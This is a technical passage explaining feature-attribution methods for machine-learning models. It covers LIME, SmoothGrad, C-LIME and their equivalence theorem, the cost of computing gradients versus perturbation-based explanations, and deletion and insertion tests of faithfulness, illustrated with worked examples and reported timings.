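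Occlusion misses features that can substitute for each other, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier example of an output that stops rising once their sum reaches 1. To detect their importance, a method has to remove several features together.

### LIME step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random groups of features and fits a linear model to the classifier's resulting outputs. LIME is designed to work with any classifier.

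1. Choose features that a person can understand, each of which is either present or absent. For text these are words. For images they are superpixels, which are patches of adjacent pixels with similar colour. The original input is then a list of ones.
2. Make altered copies by switching random features off. An absent word is deleted, and an absent superpixel turns grey.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class to be explained.
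4. Give each copy a weight $\pi = e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ with at most $K$ nonzero coefficients by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{copies}} \pi \,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the altered input and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits those $K$ by least squares.

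Suppose a mail filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.93. Deleting "prize" lowers it to 0.60, deleting "free" lowers it to 0.50, and deleting both lowers it to 0.10. Occlusion gives "free" a score of 0.43 and "prize" 0.33. A linear fit to the four versions with equal weights gives 0.465 and 0.365, because it also counts each word's effect when the other is missing. The fit predicts 0.9475 for the original message instead of 0.93, since no linear model can match all four outputs.

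Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation for one post included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed a flaw in the data that could not be seen from the accuracy alone.

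The choice of features limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no set of present and absent superpixels can express. The linear fit can also be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear among the altered copies, though the error on those copies gives some indication of this.

Shapley values are another way to combine the effects of removing groups of features. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice programs estimate the average from a sample. One of these programs, kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model much like LIME's. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) identifies two main differences: kernel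 SHAP chooses its weights so that the fit converges to the Shapley values, and it doesn't divide numerical features into ranges.

### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

SmoothGrad also samples altered copies of the input, but differentiates the score at each copy instead of recording its value. For copies $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, made by adding random noise to $x$, it returns

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i).$$

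*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the method to clean up noisy saliency maps. For images, it suggests noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and finds that using more than 50 copies makes little further visible difference.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some of SmoothGrad's noisy copies of an image contain impossible pixel values. A black pixel, for example, becomes darker than black in about half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such copies.

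*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad with a simplified LIME called C-LIME, for "continuous". C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the numerical features, queries the model at each noisy copy, fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. It omits LIME's on/off features, limit on the number of coefficients, and distance weights. Agarwal and colleagues consider the weights unnecessary because Gaussian samples already cluster around the input.

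### The equivalence theorem

Let $a$ be a random copy of $x$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues is that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected explanation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)),$$

where "expected" means the limit for a very large number of copies. The vector $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ holds the covariance of each feature with the output. If every feature gets independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score for feature $j$ is simply $\mathrm{cov}(a_j, f(a))/\sigma^2$. It's large if the output tends to rise when the noise raises that feature.

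For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which in one dimension is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density $\varphi$ around $x$ satisfies $\varphi'(a) = -\frac{a - x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi(a)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,\varphi(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,\varphi'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int (a - x)\,f(a)\,\varphi(a)\,da.$$

The last integral is the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$. The derivative of the model has disappeared, and only its outputs remain.

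C-LIME finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise $\mathbb{E}\big[(f(a) - b - w^\top (a - x))^2\big]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$. Doing the same for $w$ gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$, so $w = \Sigma^{-1} \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the integration by parts fails if the function jumps. For example, if a function steps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input, its derivative is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME returns $0.4/\sigma$, because the output still rises with the feature. SmoothGrad also returns zero for decision trees, so only C-LIME gives a useful answer for them. The theorem does hold for ReLU networks, which have kinks but no jumps.

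The theorem also explains how both methods relate to the plain gradient. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, its average over the noise differs from its value at $x$ by at most

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert a - x \rVert \le \lambda \sigma \sqrt{d},$$

which goes to zero with $\sigma$. So for a smooth model, the expected explanation of both methods approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. For a linear model, all three are equal at any noise level. For a model of the form $H(w^\top x)$, such as logistic regression, smoothing can change the length of the gradient but not the line it lies on.

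Because of the factor $\sqrt{d}$, modest noise in each feature adds up to a large change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each moves the image by about 39 units. That is about 70 times the average distance to the boundary that Wang and colleagues found in their ordinary ImageNet network. The label often stays the same because the noise moves the image by only about 0.1 in any one chosen direction, but SmoothGrad still describes a much larger neighbourhood of the image than the plain gradient does.

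Averaging stabilises the explanation for any such model, not just the single ReLU unit discussed earlier. For a gradient never longer than $G$, Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound of $G/(2\sigma)$ on the change in the expected explanation per unit of distance, however many features there are. The constant $1/2$ is slightly too small, because for $f(x) = |x|$, where $G = 1$, the averaged slope changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero. Replacing $1/2$ with 0.8 makes the bound correct.

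### How many samples each method needs

With a finite number of copies, both methods return only an estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate how many copies are enough to bring the estimate within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expected explanation with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For SmoothGrad, the number is

$$n \ge C \left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between $-1$ and 1, it is

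$$n \ge \frac{C\, d \ln(d/\delta)}{\min\big(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\; \varepsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x \rVert,\; \lVert x \rVert,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}.$$

SmoothGrad's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features $d$, while C-LIME's grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If $d$ rises from 15 to 1,500, with $\delta = 0.05$ and everything else unchanged, SmoothGrad's bound rises by a factor of 1.8 and C-LIME's by a factor of about 180. The difference can be even greater in practice, because inputs with more features usually have a larger $\lVert x \rVert$. The dependence on $\lVert x \rVert$ is probably an artefact of the proof, though, since moving the origin changes $\lVert x \rVert$ but not the fitted slopes.

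Some difference is unavoidable, because each gradient contains $d$ derivatives and each query returns a single number. If the model is linear, SmoothGrad needs only one gradient, while C-LIME needs at least $d + 1$ queries to determine $d$ slopes and an intercept. For the colour image above, that's 150,529 queries, which is a good reason to explain superpixels instead of individual pixels.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on small networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. They used an artificial dataset with two features, financial records of 10,503 Polish companies (to predict bankruptcy from 15 features), and records of 12,330 visits to online shops (to predict a purchase from 11 features). They computed both explanations for every test input with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and summed the absolute differences between them. On all three datasets, about 100 copies were enough for the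 two explanations to agree closely, far fewer than the bounds require.

They also compared the explanation of each test input with those of ten slightly altered neighbours. The largest difference shrank towards zero as the number of copies grew. For SmoothGrad, it levelled off after about 200 copies and at a lower value than for C-LIME, so SmoothGrad was more stable for a given number of copies.

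Reducing $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 0.1 and 0.01 made the methods agree sooner, whereas the theory predicts that C-LIME needs more copies when the noise is very small. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. That is plausible, since a smooth function is nearly linear in a small neighbourhood and $d + 1$ queries are enough to determine a linear function. In another test on the bankruptcy data, convergence was slower for a less accurate network, trained for 16 rounds instead of 60.

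These experiments confirm the theorem for small tables of numbers. Agarwal and colleagues removed the categorical features because the theory doesn't cover them. For images, 100 copies wouldn't be enough, because 100 queries can't determine the slopes of more than 99 features.

### Why standard LIME gives different numbers

LIME reports only $K$ features and sets the rest to zero, while a gradient usually has a nonzero entry for every feature. If C-LIME penalises the squared size of the coefficients instead of limiting their number, with strength $\kappa$, every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \kappa)$, and their ranking stays the same.

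Discretisation has a larger effect. For a table of numbers, the default version of LIME divides each feature into four ranges, or bins, that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. For each feature, the linear model receives only a 1 if the copy is in the same bin as the original, or a 0 if it isn't.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the result for a linear model. If $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the model, $m_b$ is the average sampled value in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the input's own bin, the LIME coefficient converges to

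$$\beta_j = w_j \Big( m_{b^*} - \text{average of } m_b \text{ over the other bins} \Big).$$

The coefficient is therefore the slope multiplied by the distance between the input's bin and the other bins. This resembles gradient times input with an average value as the baseline. Suppose the training values are spread evenly from $-10$ to 10 and the slope is 1 everywhere.

| Value of the feature | Derivative | LIME coefficient, four bins |
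|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 | 1 | −10 |
| −5 to 0 | 1 | −3.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 10 |

The negative coefficients are correct, because a low value of this feature lowers the score compared with the other values. But raising the feature would increase the score, so a reader who takes the sign as the direction in which to change the feature would be wrong for half of the inputs.

With five bins instead of four, an input in the middle bin gets a coefficient of zero regardless of the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features, where all the coefficients fell nearly to zero after they switched to five bins. They object that a user shouldn't be able to erase a meaningful feature by changing the bins. A coefficient of zero is badly misleading as a measure of sensitivity, though it does make sense as a comparison with the other bins, since a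 middling value neither raises nor lowers the score relative to the average.

Since the linear model uses only the bins, every input in the same combination of bins gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two patients with nearly the same weight can get quite different explanations if a bin boundary lies between their weights, whereas C-LIME's explanations have no such jumps.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the partial derivatives, but with a constant of proportionality that differs between features. They tested the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight further, irrelevant features, using distance weights based on the actual feature values. LIME gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and $-4.1$, although their derivatives are equally large, and correctly gave the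 rest about zero. Changing the width of the weights from 1 to 0.53 brought the second feature's coefficient to about zero as well.

The default weights depend on the bins instead, and their width has no effect on the coefficients for a linear model. For nonlinear models, it can still change the coefficients. In the later analysis, the coefficient of one feature in a wine dataset changed sign as the width varied.

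The default weights also do little to keep the explanation local. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width for tables as $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$. With this width, a copy that differs from the original in every bin still has a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that matches in all of them. So the fit describes the model's behaviour over most of the range of the training data. Making the width very small does not fix this, because all the coefficients then go to zero.

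### Superpixels and the replacement value

For images, the software switches each superpixel off with a probability of one half. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that if all copies have equal weight, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ converges to twice the difference between the average output with that superpixel present and the average output over all copies. This is the same as

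$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ absent}].$$

Like occlusion, LIME measures the effect of removing a patch, but it does so in images that are also missing about half of their other patches. Giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original image changes this only slightly. With the default settings, a copy that has lost half of its superpixels has a weight of 0.50, and nearly all of the 1,000 copies have lost about half, so their weights are similar.

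The methods give different scores for a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of some shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape extends over four superpixels and the replacement colour is black. Removing any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. LIME gives each about $1/8$, because removing a superpixel changes the output only if the other three are present. The Shapley values are $1/4$ each. The gradient is zero, since a slight change in brightness doesn't affect the output. None of these answers is wrong, and all four methods treat the superpixels alike, but the scores can't be compared between methods.

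For a linear model, image LIME's fit is exact, and the coefficient of a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its value and its replacement. Integrated gradients, summed over the same pixels, gives the same total if its baseline is the replacement image. Garreau and Mardaoui find experimentally that the two remain similar for sufficiently smooth models. Image LIME is thus closer to summed integrated gradients than to the plain gradient.

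The replacement also determines which features LIME can detect. By default, the software fills an absent superpixel with its own average colour. A patch of uniform blue sky then looks the same whether it is present or absent, so its coefficient is close to zero even if the model relies on the sky. Filling with black or grey would reveal the sky's effect but make it hard to detect the effect of patches that are already that colour. A fill from a generative model avoids unnatural grey areas, but it may fill the gap with sky again.

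### One function, three numbers

A function of one feature is enough to separate the three kinds of effect. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 1)}},$$

which is close to 0 below $x = 0.8$, rises steeply around $x = 1$, and is close to 1 above $x = 1.2$. At the input $x = 1.5$, the output is 0.99995.

The output is saturated here, so the gradient is only about 0.0009. The average slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is about 0.35, because many of the noisy copies fall on or beyond the steep part. C-LIME fits a line to the outputs, and its slope is also about 0.35. Occlusion sets $x$ to 0, which lowers the output by almost exactly 1.

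The first number, the gradient, is the effect of an infinitesimal change, the second is the average trend in a neighbourhood, and the third is the effect of removing the feature. The second and third also depend on choices that the gradient doesn't require.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope | Replacement value | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0065 | 1 | 0.50 |
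| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | | |
| 2 | 0.19 | | |

As the noise increases, the average slope rises when the noisy copies begin to reach the steep part, then falls as more of them land on the flat parts further away. No single noise level is correct, so a SmoothGrad map is hard to interpret unless its noise level is given. An occlusion score is also hard to interpret unless its replacement value is given.

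In this example, C-LIME also converges faster than SmoothGrad, the opposite of the experimental finding. With 100 copies and a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is about 0.10 for SmoothGrad and 0.03 for C-LIME. The slope reaches 5 at $x = 1$ but is close to zero at most of the copies, so SmoothGrad's average depends on how many copies land on the steep part. C-LIME uses only outputs, which stay between 0 and 1. If the rise were even steeper, SmoothGrad would need still more copies, while C-LIME's error would hardly change.

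## How much faster is a gradient to compute?

An input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, while LIME needs a forward pass for every altered copy of the input, often 1,000 or more. In recent timings on image models, LIME took roughly 50 to 130 times as long as a gradient. Ross and colleagues measured far larger ratios in 2017, but on networks so small that software overhead probably dominated the result.

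### Counting passes through the model

Sarpong and Commey compare how much computation attribution methods need by counting passes through the model. The table gives the number of passes for each method discussed so far, with examples for the earlier colour image with 150,528 features.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 passes |
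| Finite differences | one per feature, plus 1 | 0 | 150,529 passes |
| Occlusion | one per patch, plus 1 | 0 | 197 passes for 196 patches |
| LIME | one per altered copy | 0 | 1,000 passes for 1,000 copies |
| SmoothGrad | one per noisy copy | one per noisy copy | 100 passes for 50 copies |
| Integrated gradients | one per step | one per step | 200 passes for 100 steps |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^q$ for $q$ superpixels | 0 | about $10^{15}$ passes for 50 superpixels |

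Only the plain gradient takes little compute. Integrated gradients with 300 steps takes 600 passes, not far from the number LIME needs. Some perturbation methods need more passes than LIME. A greedy search, for example, adds one image region at a time and tries all the remaining regions at each step. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,100 forward passes for such a search over 64 regions.

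LIME also has to fit its regression. With 1,000 copies and 50 superpixels, this takes about 2.5 million multiplications. That is negligible for a large image network, where a single forward pass takes billions, but not for a very small one.

### Why one backward pass is enough

Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode differentiation, which works backwards from the score. For every intermediate value $a$, it computes $\bar a$, the derivative of the score with respect to $a$. If the forward pass multiplies two values, $c = ab$, the backward pass adds $\bar c\, b$ to $\bar a$ and $\bar c\, a$ to $\bar b$. The backward pass thus does two multiplications and two additions for each multiplication in the forward pass, and fewer operations for each addition or exponential. Together, the two passes need at most about five times as many operations as the forward pass alone, whatever the number of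 features.

For neural networks, the factor is closer to two. A layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which takes $mn$ multiplications, and the backward step multiplies by the transposed matrix, which takes another $mn$. Training needs another $mn$ for the derivatives with respect to the weights. An explanation doesn't need those derivatives, but a program will compute them anyway unless it turns them off.

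Computing the gradient backwards from a class score takes fewer multiplications than computing it forwards from the features, because a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. Ross and colleagues classified newsgroup posts with a network that had 5,000 features and hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Working backwards, the program multiplies a list of 30 numbers by a 30×50 matrix, then the resulting 50 numbers by a 50×5,000 matrix. This takes about 252,000 multiplications, the same as the forward pass. Working forwards gives the same gradient, but the program has to multiply the two matrices together, which takes 7.5 million multiplications. Finite differences would take 1.26 billion multiplications.

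Each class score needs its own backward pass, so gradients for 1,000 classes take about as much computation as a LIME explanation of one class.

Timings on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, agree with the factor of two. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares attribution methods on film reviews. Reading off the model's attention weights, which needs only a forward pass, took 0.31 seconds per review, and computing a gradient took 0.63 seconds. With Mistral-7B, the times were 0.32 and 0.81 seconds.

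### The cost in memory

The backward step for $c = ab$ uses the values of $a$ and $b$, so the program has to store them during the forward pass. A program that computes only the output can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. The memory needed for a gradient therefore grows with the depth of the network.

A program can use less of this memory if it takes more time. For a network with 100 layers, it can store the values of every tenth layer and recompute the ones in between when the backward pass reaches them. It then holds about 20 layers' values at once instead of 100, but computes roughly one extra forward pass.

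Gu and colleagues measured the memory used to search for the image regions behind a model's wrong answers to questions about photographs. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion weights, a gradient-based method related to Grad-CAM used 37.1 GB, or 16.3 GB after memory-saving changes. Their own method, TRACE, which searches using only forward passes, used 13.4 GB, about the size of the weights at two bytes each. A graphics card with 16 GB could run TRACE but not the gradient method. The gradient method was faster, at 15.4 seconds compared with 22.3 for TRACE, but these times cover the whole procedure, not a single gradient.

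### The timings from 2017

Ross and colleagues timed both methods on four datasets.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | Gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 34 | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s | 1,600 |
| Toy Colors | 75 | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s | 79,000 |
| Decoy MNIST | 784 | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s | 34,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5,000 | 2.59 s | 0.00052 s | 5,000 |

They ran the code on a laptop, had not optimised the gradient calculation, and say that the times give only a sense of scale. They also used three different LIME programs, for tables, images and text, so the rows aren't comparable. The gradient took longer for Iris-Cancer than for Toy Colors, although Iris-Cancer has fewer than half as many features.

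The number of passes can't explain ratios this large. If a gradient takes as long as two forward passes, LIME would have needed about 158,000 altered copies to take 79,000 times as long on Toy Colors. With 1,000 copies, the queries account for a factor of about 500. The network needs only 5,310 multiplications per forward pass, so fitting a regression to all 75 features takes about as much computation as the queries and raises the factor to about 1,000. Most of the rest is presumably the time LIME's software spends making the copies and choosing features. At 13 microseconds each, the gradients also look too fast for separate calls to a Python library, which suggests that the program processed many inputs together and divided the total time.

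Ross and colleagues add that the time needed to compute a gradient depends on the length of the feature vector, not the length of the document. They argue that with LIME, a long document may contain words that no altered copy leaves out, which makes the explanation depend on chance. This seems unlikely with the standard procedure, which removes about half of the words from an average copy. But LIME has more coefficients to estimate for a longer document, so it needs more copies to give a stable explanation.

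### Timings on current models

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on a single NVIDIA GPU. They averaged the times over 1,000 images and, for most methods, eight image networks.

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 21 ms |
| Gradient × input | 22 ms |
| Plain gradient | 32 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 480 ms |
| RISE (random masks) | 670 ms |
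| LIME | 1,488 ms |
| Occlusion | 11,011 ms |

LIME took 47 times as long as the plain gradient, and occlusion took 345 times as long. The fastest times are unreliable. SmoothGrad shouldn't be faster than the plain gradient, because it averages several gradients, and neither should gradient × input, which computes the plain gradient and then multiplies it by the input. Fixed overhead, such as starting up the GPU, probably makes up much of these times. If 22 milliseconds is the better estimate for a gradient, LIME took 67 times as long.

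In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) report the number of passes as well as the times, which helps to separate the effect of the method from that of the software. They used ImageBind, a large model that represents images, sound and text in a common form. LIME took 10.10 seconds for 1,000 forward passes, gradient × input took 0.079 seconds for one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients took 2.18 seconds for 80 of each. LIME therefore took 128 times as long as gradient × input, well below the factor of 500 expected from the number of passes.

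Batching is a likely reason for the difference. A GPU can process many inputs at once, so computing a single gradient for one image leaves much of it idle. LIME's altered copies don't depend on each other, so the GPU can process them in large batches. Each of LIME's forward passes took about 10 milliseconds. A gradient took 79 milliseconds on its own but 27 as part of integrated gradients. At 27 milliseconds, the ratio would be about 370.

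A program can also compute gradients for many inputs in one batch. It adds up the inputs' class scores and runs one backward pass from the sum. Each score depends only on its own input, so every input still gets its own gradient. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.6 milliseconds per step of integrated gradients for a 101-layer image network, with batches of 64 on an A100 GPU. This is presumably the time per image, since 64 forward and backward passes would take longer. So the gap persists on modern hardware. It is narrowest for a single explanation, where LIME gains most from batching, and should widen again to a factor of several hundred for many explanations at once.

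For language models, the film-review comparison includes two methods that make many altered forward passes, but it doesn't include LIME. With Llama-3.1-8B, ReAGent took 17.5 seconds per review, 28 times as long as the gradient, and Value Zeroing took 45.2 seconds, 72 times as long. Integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds. At about 0.3 seconds per forward pass, LIME with 1,000 copies would take about five minutes per review without batching.

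Perturbation can be fast if the model is small and the input has few parts. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier of single heartbeats in electrocardiograms. TS-MULE, a version of LIME for time series, took 0.02 seconds per heartbeat, and most of the other perturbation methods took between 0.5 and 2.7 seconds. A doctor waiting for one explanation would not notice if a gradient were a hundred times faster than TS-MULE.

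### When there is no gradient to compute

A backward pass needs access to the model's weights and intermediate values. Companies often offer models through an online interface that returns only outputs, which makes backpropagation impossible. LIME and occlusion still work in this case because they use only outputs.

Someone with access only to the outputs can estimate the gradient by finite differences. This takes 16 queries for a table with 15 features. For the colour image, the queries would take about 25 minutes at 10 milliseconds each, and the provider may charge for every one. If the interface also rounds probabilities to four decimal places, the effect of a small change to one pixel will usually disappear. Another option is to train a smooth imitation of the model and differentiate that, as Baehrens and colleagues did, but the gradient then describes the imitation.

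Decision trees and other models with step-function outputs have no useful gradient, even with full access to the model. A neural network's input may also come from preprocessing that isn't differentiable, such as a program that sorts measurements into categories. Backpropagation can then compute gradients with respect to the categories but not the original measurements.

For trees, at least, explanations can be fast to compute without a gradient. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values without trying every group of features. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to $TLD^2$, for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each and depth $D$. With 100 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 230,000 elementary steps.

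### Whole datasets and training

Speed matters most when someone needs many explanations. At the speeds measured on Decoy MNIST, explaining 60,000 images would take 2.7 seconds with gradients and almost 26 hours with LIME.

With large models, even gradients can take a long time to compute. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) examines which words matter when researchers use a language model to predict brain activity. The gradient × input calculations took about 1,890 hours (79 days) in total, with one H100 GPU per task and models of only one to two billion weights. For one model and one text, the calculations took almost 40 hours for brain activity but 35 minutes for next-word prediction. Brain recordings contain many separate measurements, and if each one needs its own backward pass, that could explain much of the difference.

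The amount of compute a method needs can decide whether researchers use it. *ABLE* (2026) compares language models by how strongly each word of a question affects the probability of each possible answer. It uses gradient × input partly because this needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

Training is the most demanding case, because the explanations become outdated whenever the weights change. The LIME explanations alone would take 107 days for 100 rounds of training on 60,000 images. Ross and colleagues give this delay as a reason for using gradients in training.

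Penalising a gradient takes more computation than calculating it, because training must also differentiate the gradient with respect to the weights. If a forward pass through a layer takes one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes three. With the penalty, the forward pass and the input gradient take two units, and differentiating both takes up to four more. A penalised step therefore takes about twice as long as an ordinary one and needs more memory.

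Training a second network to predict the explanations can make perturbation methods faster. Menadjiev and colleagues did this for their own method, which originally took 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, and sped it up about a thousandfold. But on the heartbeat data, the correlation between the scores and the effect of removing each region fell from 0.87 to 0.56. The second network also learns to explain one particular classifier, so it is poorly suited to use at every training step because it would need retraining as the classifier changed.

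## Are input gradients or perturbation methods more faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model's output depends on, whether or not it looks plausible to a person. For images, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, say that an explanation should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The input gradient gives the model's exact sensitivity to infinitesimal changes at a given input, and Ross and colleagues call it "necessarily faithful to the model". But it doesn't necessarily rank features by how much the prediction would change without them, and for ordinary image networks, much of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. Perturbation methods directly measure the effect of removing a feature, but their results depend on how they remove it.

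Gradients and occlusion can rank features differently even in a linear model. Take the score $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(0.1, 2)$. The gradient is $(3, 1)$ at every input, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by only 0.3, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 2, so occlusion ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature and occlusion measures the effect of setting it to zero.

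### Ross and colleagues' comparison with LIME

Ross and colleagues compared gradients with LIME on four datasets, using the same small network design for each. They built three of the datasets so that a network could classify the training examples in more than one way.

Toy Colors contains 5×5-pixel images in four possible colours. In one class, the four corners all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither condition holds. A network can therefore classify the images by either rule and ignore the other 18 pixels. In nine displayed predictions, both LIME and the gradient marked the corners. Ross and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the corner rule, as it did every time they retrained it. Recolouring the corners of some test images would have confirmed this directly.

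20 Newsgroups is the collection of posts about atheism and Christianity that LIME's inventors had used. The network was 94% accurate. In the displayed posts, input gradients and LIME gave similar weights and the same signs to the words that both picked out. Some of these words made sense, such as "church" for Christianity, but both methods also linked "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism. LIME listed fewer words, especially for long posts, partly because the user must set the number of words in advance.

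Decoy MNIST adds a 4×4 grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so a 3 gets 180 and a 7 gets 80. In the test images, the shade is random. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same design on ordinary digits. In an example from Ross and colleagues, the network classified a 7 as a 3, and both LIME and the input gradient marked the square. LIME better showed that the digit itself also mattered, because it removes large chunks of the image. The gradient sometimes better showed where extra strokes would change the prediction.

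Iris-Cancer joins four measurements of a flower to thirty measurements of a breast tumour in each of its 100 examples, so that the type of flower always matches the type of tumour. The network's average accuracy was 92% over 350 random splits of the data, and it fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set. The gradients showed that the network used the flower measurements, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even when Ross and colleagues varied how LIME altered the data.

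Iris-Cancer is the most informative of the four comparisons because the drop in accuracy is evidence from outside both methods. That evidence is limited, though, because the network was still right 81% of the time without the flower measurements, so it must also have used the tumour measurements. The drop is also an average, so it doesn't show what mattered in any one prediction. Ross and colleagues add that the dataset may be a pathological case for LIME, which works best when it can mask a small number of meaningful chunks.

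They judged agreement from displayed examples, without computing a score such as a rank correlation over a whole test set. The comparison shows that LIME and gradients can agree, but not how often. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong about what a prediction depends on.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions, starting with the highest, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a small area under the score curve is good. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good. Researchers use these tests widely because the tests don't require a known correct explanation.

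They do require a definition of "removing" a feature. In the linear example, the score starts at 2.3. If removal means setting a feature to zero, removing $x_2$ first lowers the score to 0.3, while removing $x_1$ first lowers it only to 2.0, so occlusion's ranking does better. If removal means subtracting a random amount between 0 and 1, the average drop for the same model and input is 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so the gradient's ranking does better.

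Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this happens for linear models in general. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible score when the deletion test replaces features with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the test adds uniform noise. They define the noise as between 0 and 1, so the score falls fastest when noise is added first to the features with the most negative derivatives. A deletion test with zeros therefore favours the methods that estimate the effect of setting features to zero.

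The same problem affects deep networks. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. They repeated the deletion test with different replacements, including noise, a single value and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on the replacement.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more reliable. An insertion test starts with an image made up entirely of the replacement, which is unlike anything the network saw in training. About 80% of the insertion score came from such unnatural images, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. The insertion test may therefore mostly reward methods that quickly make the image look normal again. For most replacements, the network confidently predicted a class even when the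 image contained nothing else.

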